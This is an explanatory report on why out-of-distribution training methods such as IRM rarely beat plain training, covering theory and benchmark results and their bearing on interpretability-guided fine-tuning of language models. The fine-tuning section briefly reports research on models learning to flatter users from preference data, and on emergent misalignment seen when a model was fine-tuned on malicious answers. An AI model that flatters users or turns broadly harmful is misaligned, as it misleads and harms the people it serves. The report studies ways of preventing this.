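# Why most out-of-distribution methods failed to beat plain training, and what that means for interpretability-guided fine-tuning

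## Training data, new conditions and the plain baseline

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. People who train models usually assume that later examples will come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of input, in the same proportions, with the same right answers. This assumption often fails, and a model that tested well can begin to make mistakes when a hospital replaces its scanner or an ecologist moves a camera to another valley. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift and data from the changed conditions out-of-distribution, or OOD. Since about 2011, they have been designing training methods to protect models against distribution shift. When they later gave those methods and ordinary training the same tuning, most of the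 methods performed no better than ordinary training.

### The cow on the beach

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the field's standard example, a hypothetical neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. In the training pictures, most cows are in green pastures and most camels are in deserts. The network reaches a low training error by labeling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, so it fails on cows standing on a sandy beach.

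This was a thought experiment, though it had a real seed. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in a pasture the top label was "cow", at a confidence of 0.99. For two seaside pictures the top five labels included "beach" and "water" and no cow at all. (Later papers sometimes merge the two stories: *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) credits Beery and colleagues with training a network on cows and camels.)

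The main experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence than the three photographs. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, taken by camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when they sense heat or motion. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on other pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine new ones in the same region with the same species. The classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at the familiar locations and 41.04% wrong at the new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. Removing most of the scenery therefore roughly halved the errors at both kinds of location, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Background is at most part of the problem, and lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

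### Domains and empirical risk

A domain, or environment, is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one camera location or one hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) represents domain $d$ as a set of pairs $(x_i^d, y_i^d)$ of an input and its correct answer, drawn independently from a distribution $P(X^d, Y^d)$. There is a shift between two domains when their distributions differ.

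Plain training ignores which domain an example came from. It needs a loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$, which measures how wrong the model's answer $f(x)$ is when the right answer is $y$. Ideally one would minimize the expected loss over the whole distribution, but nobody has the whole distribution, so one minimizes the average over the $n$ examples at hand:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

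This average is called the empirical risk, and minimizing it is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). When the training data come from several domains, plain training pools them and minimizes the same average.

A numerical example shows how that can go wrong. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one domain stand on green pasture and 90% in the other. Suppose that camels stand on sand in the same proportions, that the two domains are equally large, and that the animal's shape, often blurred or half hidden, identifies it correctly only 75% of the time. On the pooled data, a rule based on background alone is right 85% of the time and a rule based on shape alone 75%. If the two clues err independently, the most accurate rule that uses both still follows the background whenever they disagree, so plain training does its job on this data when it learns to follow the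 background. On a coast where only 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of camels on sand, the background rule's accuracy drops to 10%, while the shape rule's stays at 75%.

Real shapes are usually clearer than that, and a model then uses the background more for convenience. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes the background as "a very easy signal to use". Using it adds almost nothing to the training loss.

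The green background is a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in training but not under the conditions of use. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on where the model will be used. Grass is a good clue for a farmer whose camera will never leave the pasture, and nothing in a single pooled dataset shows that it would fail elsewhere. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* cites a more serious example from DeGrave and colleagues (2020), in which models trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on where the images came from instead of the state of the lungs.

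Keeping the training domains separate preserves information that pooling discards. If grass appears with cows 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, a learner could in principle use the difference to detect that the link is unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues object that the standard practice of shuffling the data destroys this evidence, since shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us." Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain, so it can detect a spurious link only if the link's strength varies between domains. It could not detect the link between grass and cows if the figure were 85% in both countries. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, builds its training sets with correlations of different strengths for this reason.

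### What can change

Any distribution of inputs and answers factors as $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$, where $P(X)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(Y \mid X)$ is how likely each answer is for a given input. Shifts are usually classified by which factor changes. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) defines covariate shift as variation in $P(X)$ across domains and concept shift as variation in $P(Y \mid X)$. The cow example is easier to understand if we distinguish three situations.

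The inputs may change while the correct labels stay the same. If the ecologist's new camera shoots in infrared or stands in snow, its picture of a cow looks unlike anything in the training set, but the correct label is still "cow". *WildIng* (2026) studies a large change of this kind, between camera traps on the African savanna and in the American Southwest.

A spurious correlation may change. For example, cows on sand are a minority in the training data but the majority in the new domain. This is covariate shift if the animal's shape is clear, because the full image then determines the answer in every domain. $P(Y \mid X)$ stays constant, and only the correlation between background and animal changes. If the shape is ambiguous, as in the arithmetic above, the background carries real information about the answer, so $P(Y \mid X)$ changes too and the shift is a concept shift.

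Finally, the right answer for the same input may change, which is called concept shift. One wildlife survey labels a zebu "cattle" and another labels it "other". A model trained on the first survey cannot learn the second survey's convention from pictures alone, whatever the training method, because the pictures don't contain it. *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (2023), a review for radio engineers, notes that most algorithms deal only with covariate shift and that work on classification usually leaves out concept shift. The review also lists label shift, a change in how common each class is. Camera-trap data has plenty of label shift because each location has its own mix of species.

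### With and without a look at the new domain

Suppose the ecologist has already collected a month of unlabelled photographs from the new valley. Training on these together with the old labelled ones is called domain adaptation. If the camera is not up yet, the problem is domain generalization, which means training on several labelled domains to do well on a new one without any data from it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues' survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) states the condition as "using only source data for model learning". Earlier work used the terms more loosely. Beery and colleagues call generalizing to a new camera location an instance of domain adaptation, although their task allows no training data from that location. They also extended a published adaptation method to their many locations and saw no improvement over the baseline, an early example of the failures this report examines.

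Without data from the new domain, researchers can neither train on it nor use it to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. These include the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. Researchers normally keep some labelled examples out of training as validation data, train with several settings and keep the model that does best on those examples. Choosing hyperparameters, checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and model variants is called model selection. Validation data resemble the test data in ordinary machine learning, but in domain generalization no validation data from the test domain are available, and using some anyway is called oracle selection. Beery and colleagues took a middle course by setting aside one location, used for neither training nor testing, to pick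 the checkpoint they expected to do best at new locations.

Many methods for OOD data add a term to the loss, and each such term brings settings of its own. The practical version of IRM minimizes

$$\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}^e(f)$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in training domain $e$ and the penalty measures how far a shared classifier is from optimal in that domain. At $\lambda = 0$ this is plain training, with each domain weighted equally. At a very large $\lambda$ the optimizer may satisfy the penalty by giving up on prediction, since a model that ignores its input can be perfectly invariant and perfectly useless. Somebody has to pick a number in between.

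Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz searched over four settings for plain training on photographs: learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) and dropout (switching off random units during training). For IRM they searched over the same four, $\lambda$, which they sampled between 0.1 and 100,000, and the number of steps over which the penalty phases in. They gave each method twenty random draws per test domain. Extra settings give a researcher who uses the test domain to choose them more chances to fit that domain, but otherwise they add chances to land on a bad value. A method whose $\lambda$ can go to zero includes plain training as a special case, so when it does worse, the cause is the choice of settings or chance.

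Fine-tuning, a term used for both image and language models, means taking a model already trained on a large general dataset and training it further on a smaller one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz started most of their runs from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so what they call ERM in those runs is plain fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning by looking inside

Developers fine-tune language models on examples of good answers, or on pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. These data contain spurious correlations too. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such correlations in preference data unintentionally teach models to use excessive formatting or flatter the user.

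Interpretability researchers try to catch this inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call these lists rich in information and, as raw numbers, opaque to a human reader. One way in is to look for a direction, a vector in the space of activations that stands, or seems to stand, for a concept or trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, get one by subtraction. They collect answers that show a trait and answers that show its opposite, run the model on both sets, average the activations at a given layer, and take the difference:

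$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{anti-trait}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations pushes the model towards the trait, but this method requires knowing which trait to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids that requirement. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has a meaning a person can name. The second network is needed because models represent more features than they have neurons, so reading neurons one at a time does not reveal the features, as *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains.

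In interpretability-guided fine-tuning, the developer uses a reading of this kind to decide what to add, remove, penalize or filter. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, add a trait's direction during training so that the weights don't have to learn the trait (preventive steering), subtract a concept's score from the reward, or drop the training examples that the concept explains. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company whose staff worked on both of the fine-tuning papers just cited, gives the example of training a model on arithmetic written in pirate-speak so that it learns the arithmetic but not the pirate-speak. The essay also cites emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, as a reason to want such control. These are stated aims, and they closely resemble those of domain generalization,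 because in both cases the developer has only the training data and wants to influence how the model behaves on inputs that nobody trained on. Like domain generalization methods, these methods also add settings to choose. Subtracting a concept's score $s$ from a reward $r$ gives $r - \lambda s$, which requires choosing $\lambda$, and preventive steering requires choosing a layer and a strength.

### What would count as a win

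Why do methods built for changed conditions so rarely beat plain training, and do the same causes apply when the method reads activations? Answering this requires a strict definition of "beating plain training". The method and plain training must start from the same pretrained model and the same data, with the same number of tuning trials and the same selection rule. The method must then do better on a held-out shift, a change of conditions that nobody used to design or tune either of them, by more than the scatter between repeated runs. On roughly these terms, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method more than one percentage point ahead of plain training on average.

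Averaging performance over domains is only one way to compare methods. Arjovsky and colleagues instead aim to minimize the worst-case risk, $\max_e R^e(f)$, over all the environments that might occur. A method can do worse than plain training on average but better on the worst domain, so researchers need to state which measure they will use before they compare the two.

For language models, the plain baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. A method should be scored on both the unwanted traits it prevents and the useful learning it preserves, because a method that blocked all learning would prevent every unwanted trait. Grant and colleagues measured both by fine-tuning a model on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters, with the capitals standing in for something harmless worth learning. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 91.9 out of 100 for "evil" and wrote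 99.4% of its letters as capitals. Moderate preventive steering lowered the evil score to 37.5 and the share of capitals to 50.8%. Stronger steering removed nearly all of the malice but also blocked the capitals.

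## Theory: what invariance can and cannot guarantee

No training method can generalize to arbitrary new data. If the labels in a new domain could follow any rule, data from the training domains would carry no information about them. Every method for new domains therefore assumes that something stays the same across domains, and theorems about the method depend on that assumption. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) takes its assumption from causal inference.

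### From causes to a training objective

A variable's direct causes predict it in the same way everywhere, as long as nobody intervenes on the variable itself. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) calls this principle modularity and infers from it that a classifier that uses only the causes of the label keeps working when other parts of the system change.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the principle with a cause $X_1$, a target $Y$ and an effect $X_2$:

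$$X_1 = \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Let $\sigma^2$ be 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Regressing $Y$ on its cause $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains. Regressing $Y$ on both variables gives its effect $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, and gives $X_1$ a coefficient below 0.1. Plain training therefore relies on the effect, which lowers the error on the training data. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the mean squared error is 0.91 using both variables and 10 using the cause alone. But if someone holds $X_2$ at one million in a new domain, the predictions from both variables are off by more than 900,000, while those from the cause alone are as accurate as before.

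Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen had turned this idea into a method in 2016. Their invariant causal prediction goes through subsets of the measured variables and keeps those whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every domain. Arjovsky explains in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), why the method does not work for images. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the measured variables must themselves be the causes and effects. Individual pixels are not, because the features that identify a cow in a picture are spread over thousands of them.

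IRM replaces the search over variables with a learned representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features. A classifier $w$ then turns the features into an answer. In its ideal form, IRM is a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

The outer level minimizes the training loss, as plain training does, and the inner level requires a single classifier to be optimal in every domain. For the usual loss functions, this means that pictures with the same feature value under $\Phi$ must have the same average label in every domain. The green background in the cow example does not meet this condition.

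Solving this directly would mean running one optimization inside every step of another, so Arjovsky and colleagues simplified it. They replaced the constraint with a penalty of weight $\lambda$. They first considered penalizing the distance between $w$ and each domain's best classifier, but that penalty jumps at exactly the solution they wanted, so they used the slope of the loss, which is zero when $w$ is optimal. And since $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling of $w$, they froze $w$ at the number 1. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

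$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network and $w$ is a dummy factor that multiplies its output. The gradient shows whether the loss in domain $e$ would fall if all the outputs were scaled slightly up or down, which makes the network more or less confident. Suppose a network uses only the background and is 85% confident in its answers. More confidence would lower the loss in a domain where the background is right 90% of the time, and less confidence would lower it where the background is right 80% of the time. Neither gradient is zero, so the penalty is positive. A network that uses a shape that is equally reliable in both domains can set its confidence correctly for both, which makes the penalty zero.

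Testing one multiplying factor is a weaker check than testing every possible classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether some non-invariant predictor could have both a low penalty and a low training loss.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a task built so that plain training would fail. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so that even a model that recognised every digit would score only 75%. They then coloured each image red or green, with the colour matching the final label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

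In the pooled training data, colour therefore matches the label 85% of the time and shape 75%, the same figures as for background and animal in the cow example above. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs. The last row is a calculated optimum.

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Plain training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
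| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 |

Plain training learned to predict labels from colour, so its accuracy fell far below chance when that relationship reversed. Compared with plain training, IRM was 17 points less accurate in the training domains and 50 points more accurate in the test domain. It was still six points less accurate there than the greyscale network, which could not use colour, and its test accuracy varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points compared with 0.4 for the greyscale network.

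Arjovsky proves in his thesis that two training domains are enough for a family of problems that includes this one. In these problems, a hidden cause (the digit's shape) determines a two-valued label, up to a constant rate of noise. The label determines a two-valued effect (the colour), with a noise rate that differs between domains, and the input is a reversible mixture of cause and effect. Except for coincidental pairs of noise rates, any representation that is invariant across the two domains must then discard the colour. The proof assumes full invariance, tested against every possible classifier and with exact knowledge of the distributions, but IRMv1 enforces a weaker condition.

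Outside this family, the guarantees require many domains. For linear problems with $d$ observed dimensions and a representation of rank $r$ (the number of independent features it keeps), Arjovsky and colleagues require about $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently varied domains. With 100 dimensions and 10 features, that is 100 domains. The thesis's nonlinear theorem requires roughly as many domains as the model has parameters per feature, so a network with a million parameters and 100 features would need 10,000. Arjovsky calls that theorem "mostly illustrative" because he could not prove that typical sets of domains are varied in the way it assumes.

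Ahuja and colleagues removed a different obstacle, the difficulty of the two-level optimization. They replace it with a game in which an ensemble has one classifier per training domain, and each classifier is adjusted to lower the loss on its own domain. They prove that the equilibria of this game, where changing one classifier alone cannot lower its domain's loss, are exactly the invariant predictors, for many nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones. But a finite set of domains may, as they point out, have invariant predictors other than the causal one, so a better way of finding invariant predictors can still find a wrong one.

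### How many domains it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the wrong ones survive. In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and two groups of hidden features depend on it:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same relationship to the label in every domain. The $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ have a mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that change from domain to domain. The learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ training domains, but observes only $x = f(z_c, z_e)$. This function mixes the two groups of features, though one could in principle recover both from $x$.

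Suppose first that $f$ is linear. If $E > d_e$, then except in degenerate cases, any representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier does not use the environmental features, and IRM succeeds. If $E \le d_e$ and the domains' means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. IRM minimizes training loss among the representations that satisfy its constraint, so perfect optimization produces a predictor that wrongly uses environmental features.

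For example, suppose the environmental features are greenness and brightness, with equal noise, and their means for cows are $(1, 2)$ in one country and $(2, 1)$ in the other. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has mean 3 in both countries, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both and IRM does not exclude the sum. In a new country with means $(-2, -1)$, the sum has mean $-3$ and indicates the wrong class. A third training country with means $(1, 1)$ would have ruled out the sum, whose mean there is 2, and no other nonzero weighting of the two features has the same mean in all three. Each additional domain removes one such combination, so removing them all takes more domains than there are environmental features.

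Colored MNIST has one environmental feature and two training domains, which puts it above the threshold, though only loosely, since the images are not a linear function of shape and colour. Photographs probably fall below it, because background, light, season and camera all vary between locations, and each may amount to many features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect $d_e$ to be much larger than $E$ for such data. They also prove that below the threshold a predictor can meet the constraint using environmental features alone, and that it beats the best invariant predictor in every domain where those features are informative enough.

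If $f$ may be nonlinear, more domains no longer help in the same way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that switches between two behaviours. They draw a ball around each training domain's typical environmental features, large enough to hold nearly all of its examples. Inside the balls the representation passes on only the invariant features, and outside them it passes on everything. On the training data it therefore looks almost perfectly invariant. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

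$$p_\epsilon = \exp\{-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\}$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 environmental features and $\epsilon = 2$, that is fewer than four examples in a million, and the IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this share. In a test domain whose mean lies far enough from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the model behaves like the product of plain training. If the environmental features there point the opposite way strongly enough, it gets almost everything wrong.

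The same constructions also cause failures in several successors of IRM, such as penalties on the variance of the loss across domains. The guarantee holds if the training domains cover the range of possible domains, but plain training would then do about as well.

This nonlinear theorem shows that a network could satisfy the penalty and still fail. It does not show that gradient descent would arrive at such a switch, which is a contrived function. The linear theorem is closer to describing what training would do, because the flawed solution there has the lowest loss, but it holds only for Gaussian features in a linear mixture. Together, the theorems remove the reason for expecting IRM to work on photographs from a handful of domains, without proving that it must fail on them.

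### Two bits that defeat the practical version

The practical form of IRM may give the wrong answer even where the ideal form gives the right one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this with a two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the shape $X_1$ and the colour $X_2$ are each copies of $Y$ with random errors. Shape is wrong 10% of the time in every domain, while colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain.

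Consider predictions of the form $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-Y)^2$. Multiplying $f$ by a factor near 1 cannot lower the loss when $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$, so practical IRM with a very large $\lambda$ demands this equality in every training domain. Write $b$ for the average of $X_2Y$, which is 0.6 in one training domain and 0.5 in the other. The average of $X_1Y$ is 0.8 in both, and the condition becomes

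$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 1.6\,b\,w_1w_2 = 0.8\,w_1 + b\,w_2$$

For this to hold at both values of $b$, the terms containing $b$ must balance by themselves. They do if $w_2 = 0$, which gives the invariant predictor $0.8X_1$ (or the predictor that is always zero). They also balance if $w_1 = 0.625$, whatever $w_2$ is, and the remaining terms then give $w_2 \approx \pm 0.33$. The predictor $0.625X_1 + 0.33X_2$ therefore uses colour but has zero penalty. When colour becomes more reliable, the predictor matches the label better, so its outputs should be larger. Its two features also agree more often, which already makes the outputs larger. At $w_1 = 0.625$ these two effects cancel for every value of $b$, so the penalty would stay at zero even with more training domains of this kind.

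The flawed predictor also has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, about 0.16 against 0.18, so practical IRM selects it. Plain training gives the colour a weight of about 0.25, and practical IRM gives it more, even though it was designed to remove the colour. In the test domain, the loss is 0.18 for the invariant predictor, about 0.3 for plain training and 0.38 for practical IRM. The ideal form of IRM would have rejected the flawed predictor, because its output reveals both bits and the right answer given both bits differs between the domains.

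All three predictors in this example follow the shape whenever the clues disagree, so each is right 90% of the time in every domain. Practical IRM has a worse loss because it assigns the wrong confidence to its predictions. The example still matters because it follows the design of Colored MNIST, the experiment that made IRM well known. The same algebra has a second solution only when shape is wrong less than about 15% of the time, and in Colored MNIST it is wrong 25% of the time. For this loss at least, the shortcut in the penalty does no harm at the original benchmark's noise level, but it does harm in a cleaner task that seems easier.

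*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), which proposes a rival to IRMv1, reports losses consistent with this account on two variants of Colored MNIST. On the first variant, a reference model had a loss of 0.22 in training and 0.24 in test, while one implementation of IRMv1 had 0.17 in training and 0.47 in test. The lower training loss suggests that the IRMv1 model still used the colour. Another implementation had a loss of 0.69 in training and test on both variants. This is the natural logarithm of 2, the loss of a model that gives every answer a probability of one half, so this implementation had apparently satisfied the penalty by making uninformative predictions. Plain training did worse than either implementation in test, with a loss of 0.73 on the first variant and 1.44 on the second, and the rival method did best.

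With finite data, the shape might predict the label correctly 75.2% of the time in one domain and 74.9% in the other, and a strict demand for invariance would then reject the shape as well. In practice $\lambda$ has to be large enough to exclude the colour but small enough to keep the shape despite sampling noise, and none of these theorems gives its value.

### When pooling is already the best rule

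The results so far concern whether a method finds the stable features. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, asked how much there is to gain from information about domains in the first place. They treat each domain as a random draw from a population of domains. At test time the classifier may receive metadata $M$, which is partial information about the domain, such as a description of the camera or a batch of unlabelled pictures from it. The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with given information. Zhu and colleagues define one Bayes risk for a classifier that receives only the input ($R^*_{\text{pool}}$), one for a classifier that also receives the metadata ($R^*_{\text{DI}}$, for "domain-informed") and one for a classifier that knows the domain exactly ($R^*_{\text{full}}$). More information cannot hurt the best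 classifier, so

$$R^*_{\text{pool}} \ \ge\ R^*_{\text{DI}} \ \ge\ R^*_{\text{full}}$$

This ordering partly explains why most out-of-distribution methods failed to beat plain training. IRM and most of its competitors use domain labels during training, but their trained classifiers receive only the input. Their average error over the population of domains therefore cannot go below $R^*_{\text{pool}}$, and plain training approaches the same limit given a flexible model and enough data from enough domains.

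Theorem 1 measures the value of the metadata. Let $\gamma(x,m)$ be the margin, the difference in probability between the most likely and the second most likely label for input $x$ and metadata $m$. Let $f^*_{\text{pool}}$ and $f^*_{\text{DI}}$ be the best classifiers without and with metadata. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbb{1}_{f^*_{\text{pool}} \ne f^*_{\text{DI}}}\right] \ \le\ R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{DI}} \ \le\ \Pr\left(f^*_{\text{pool}} \ne f^*_{\text{DI}}\right)$$

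Metadata therefore helps to the extent that it changes the best answer, and it helps most where the new answer is much more likely to be right than the old one. Suppose the two wildlife surveys that label a zebu differently are equally common, each follows its own convention 90% of the time, and every picture shows a zebu. The lowest possible error rate is then 50% for a classifier that isn't told which survey a picture comes from and 10% for one that is. The best classifiers of each kind disagree half the time with a margin of 0.8, so the theorem puts the gain between 0.4 and 0.5, and the actual gain is 0.4.

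If one function of the input is the best classifier in every domain, using separate classifiers for each domain gains nothing. Zhu and colleagues call such a function a universal Bayes classifier, and when one exists, training on pooled data is enough. For example, a giraffe has the same label in a photograph and in a cartoon, so knowing the image type doesn't help. The opposite case is posterior drift, a concept shift large enough to change the best answer. If the margin is at least $\gamma$ everywhere, and two randomly drawn pieces of metadata lead to different best answers with probability at least $\epsilon$, then ignoring the metadata raises the error rate by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. In the zebu example, this bound is 0.2.

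These results describe the best possible classifiers and don't determine what a network learns from three or four domains. A network trained on pastures may call a cow on a beach a camel, even if the cow is clearly visible and so meets the condition for a universal Bayes classifier. The theorem rules out missing information as the cause of that error, which leaves too few domains and what the network happened to learn from them. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how much data the two methods need and likewise finds that the better choice depends on the process that generates the data.

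An average over domains also hides why invariance is useful. In Colored MNIST, label noise makes colour informative, so the best rule changes with the domain. Someone who knew that the colours had reversed in the test domain could reverse the colour rule and be right 90% of the time there, compared with 75% at most from shape. The invariant rule ignores colour, so it gives up this gain and the one available in training, but its accuracy stays at 75% however the link between colour and label changes.

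### Telling the model about the domain

Zhu and colleagues tested the theory by adding metadata to the model's input and otherwise training as usual. Their clearest case of posterior drift is a sentiment dataset in which four or five people rated each sentence on a five-point scale and disagreed about 40% of the time. Each annotator counts as a domain, and the metadata is the annotator's demographic profile. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on 59,235 sentences. Pooling and GroupDRO (which minimizes the loss of the worst-off training group) both reached 49.1% accuracy, CORAL (which aligns feature statistics across domains) reached 48.4%, and IRM reached 48.1%. Adding the profile to the input raised accuracy to 90.5%.

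The theory predicts the failure of the three special methods, since none of them gives the finished classifier information about whose opinion to predict. The size of the jump calls for more caution, because the profile's twelve fields, which include age, region, income, education and politics, are nearly enough to identify a person. If some annotators appear in both the training and the test data, the model may have learned individual habits that would not carry over to new annotators. The gain also depends on how the model uses the profile. When Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained a linear classifier on its features, adding the profile improved the result by less than one point. With a small neural network on the same frozen features, the gain was 23 to 30 points. A linear classifier can only add a fixed correction for each annotator, whereas a neural network can make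 the effect of the sentence's features depend on the profile.

The effect was much smaller on Amazon product reviews. Each reviewer is a domain, the task is to predict the star rating, and the metadata consists of 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. None of the 1,334 test reviewers appeared in the training data. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. The average gain of 1.2 points is barely larger than the pooled runs' standard deviation of 1.1 points over three trials. The informed model also receives an unlabelled sample from the new domain at test time, which plain training does not use.

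Zhu and colleagues used PACS as a task with little or no posterior drift. It contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained linear classifiers on frozen image models and supplied the style as a short text such as "a pencil sketch". Adding this description raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points with small image models and by 0 to 0.8 points with large ones. The large CLIP model scored 98.6% with or without it. In theory, such gains can occur when the model is too limited to represent the universal classifier, and they should vanish as models become more flexible. PACS is a standard domain generalization dataset, so the field has tested many of its methods on a task where the picture alone is enough to identify the object.

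## Benchmarks that gave every method the same tuning

Researchers who proposed a method for handling new domains used to test it themselves, each with their own datasets, network and way of choosing settings, which some never described. When a method beat plain training, readers often could not tell whether the gain came from the method, a larger network, more careful tuning or a look at the test data. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed about a hundred articles from the previous decade and reran well-known methods under identical conditions in one software package, DomainBed. Most of the methods lost their advantage over plain training, and many later comparisons have followed the same protocol.

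### DomainBed

The first version of the paper, from July 2020, compares plain training with eight special methods, including IRM and CORAL. MMD, like CORAL, matches the statistics of the network's features across domains. DANN and its variant C-DANN have the same aim but use adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the domain from the features while the main network learns features that make the prediction fail. MLDG, a meta-learning method, treats some of the training domains as a test set at each step and favours updates that also improve results on them. GroupDRO gives more weight to the domains with larger errors. Mixup trains on blends of two images from different domains, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

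The seven datasets, which include Colored MNIST, differ in what changes between domains. Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits rotated by known angles. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with images in other styles. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita consists of camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues' study.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among them by three different rules. The figures below use one of these rules, training-domain validation, which picks the combination with the highest accuracy on examples held back from the training domains. A method can win because its 20 draws were lucky, so they repeated the entire study three times with new settings, new initial weights and new splits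 of the data. They trained 45,900 networks for the first version of the paper.

The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets, in percent, for the nine methods that appear in both versions of the paper.

| Method | First version (2020) | Later version (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 63.3 |
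| DANN | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 65.4 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 64.8 |

In the first version, the best special method averaged 0.2 points above plain training, and IRM averaged a full point below it. Under this selection rule, every method scored about 98% on Rotated MNIST and about 52% on Colored MNIST, so IRM gained nothing even on the latter, which its inventors had built for it. The methods can be distinguished only on the other five datasets. Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, the largest of the five, where it scored 35.7% and plain training scored 41.2%. Without DomainNet, IRM would average 71.1% and plain training 71.3%.

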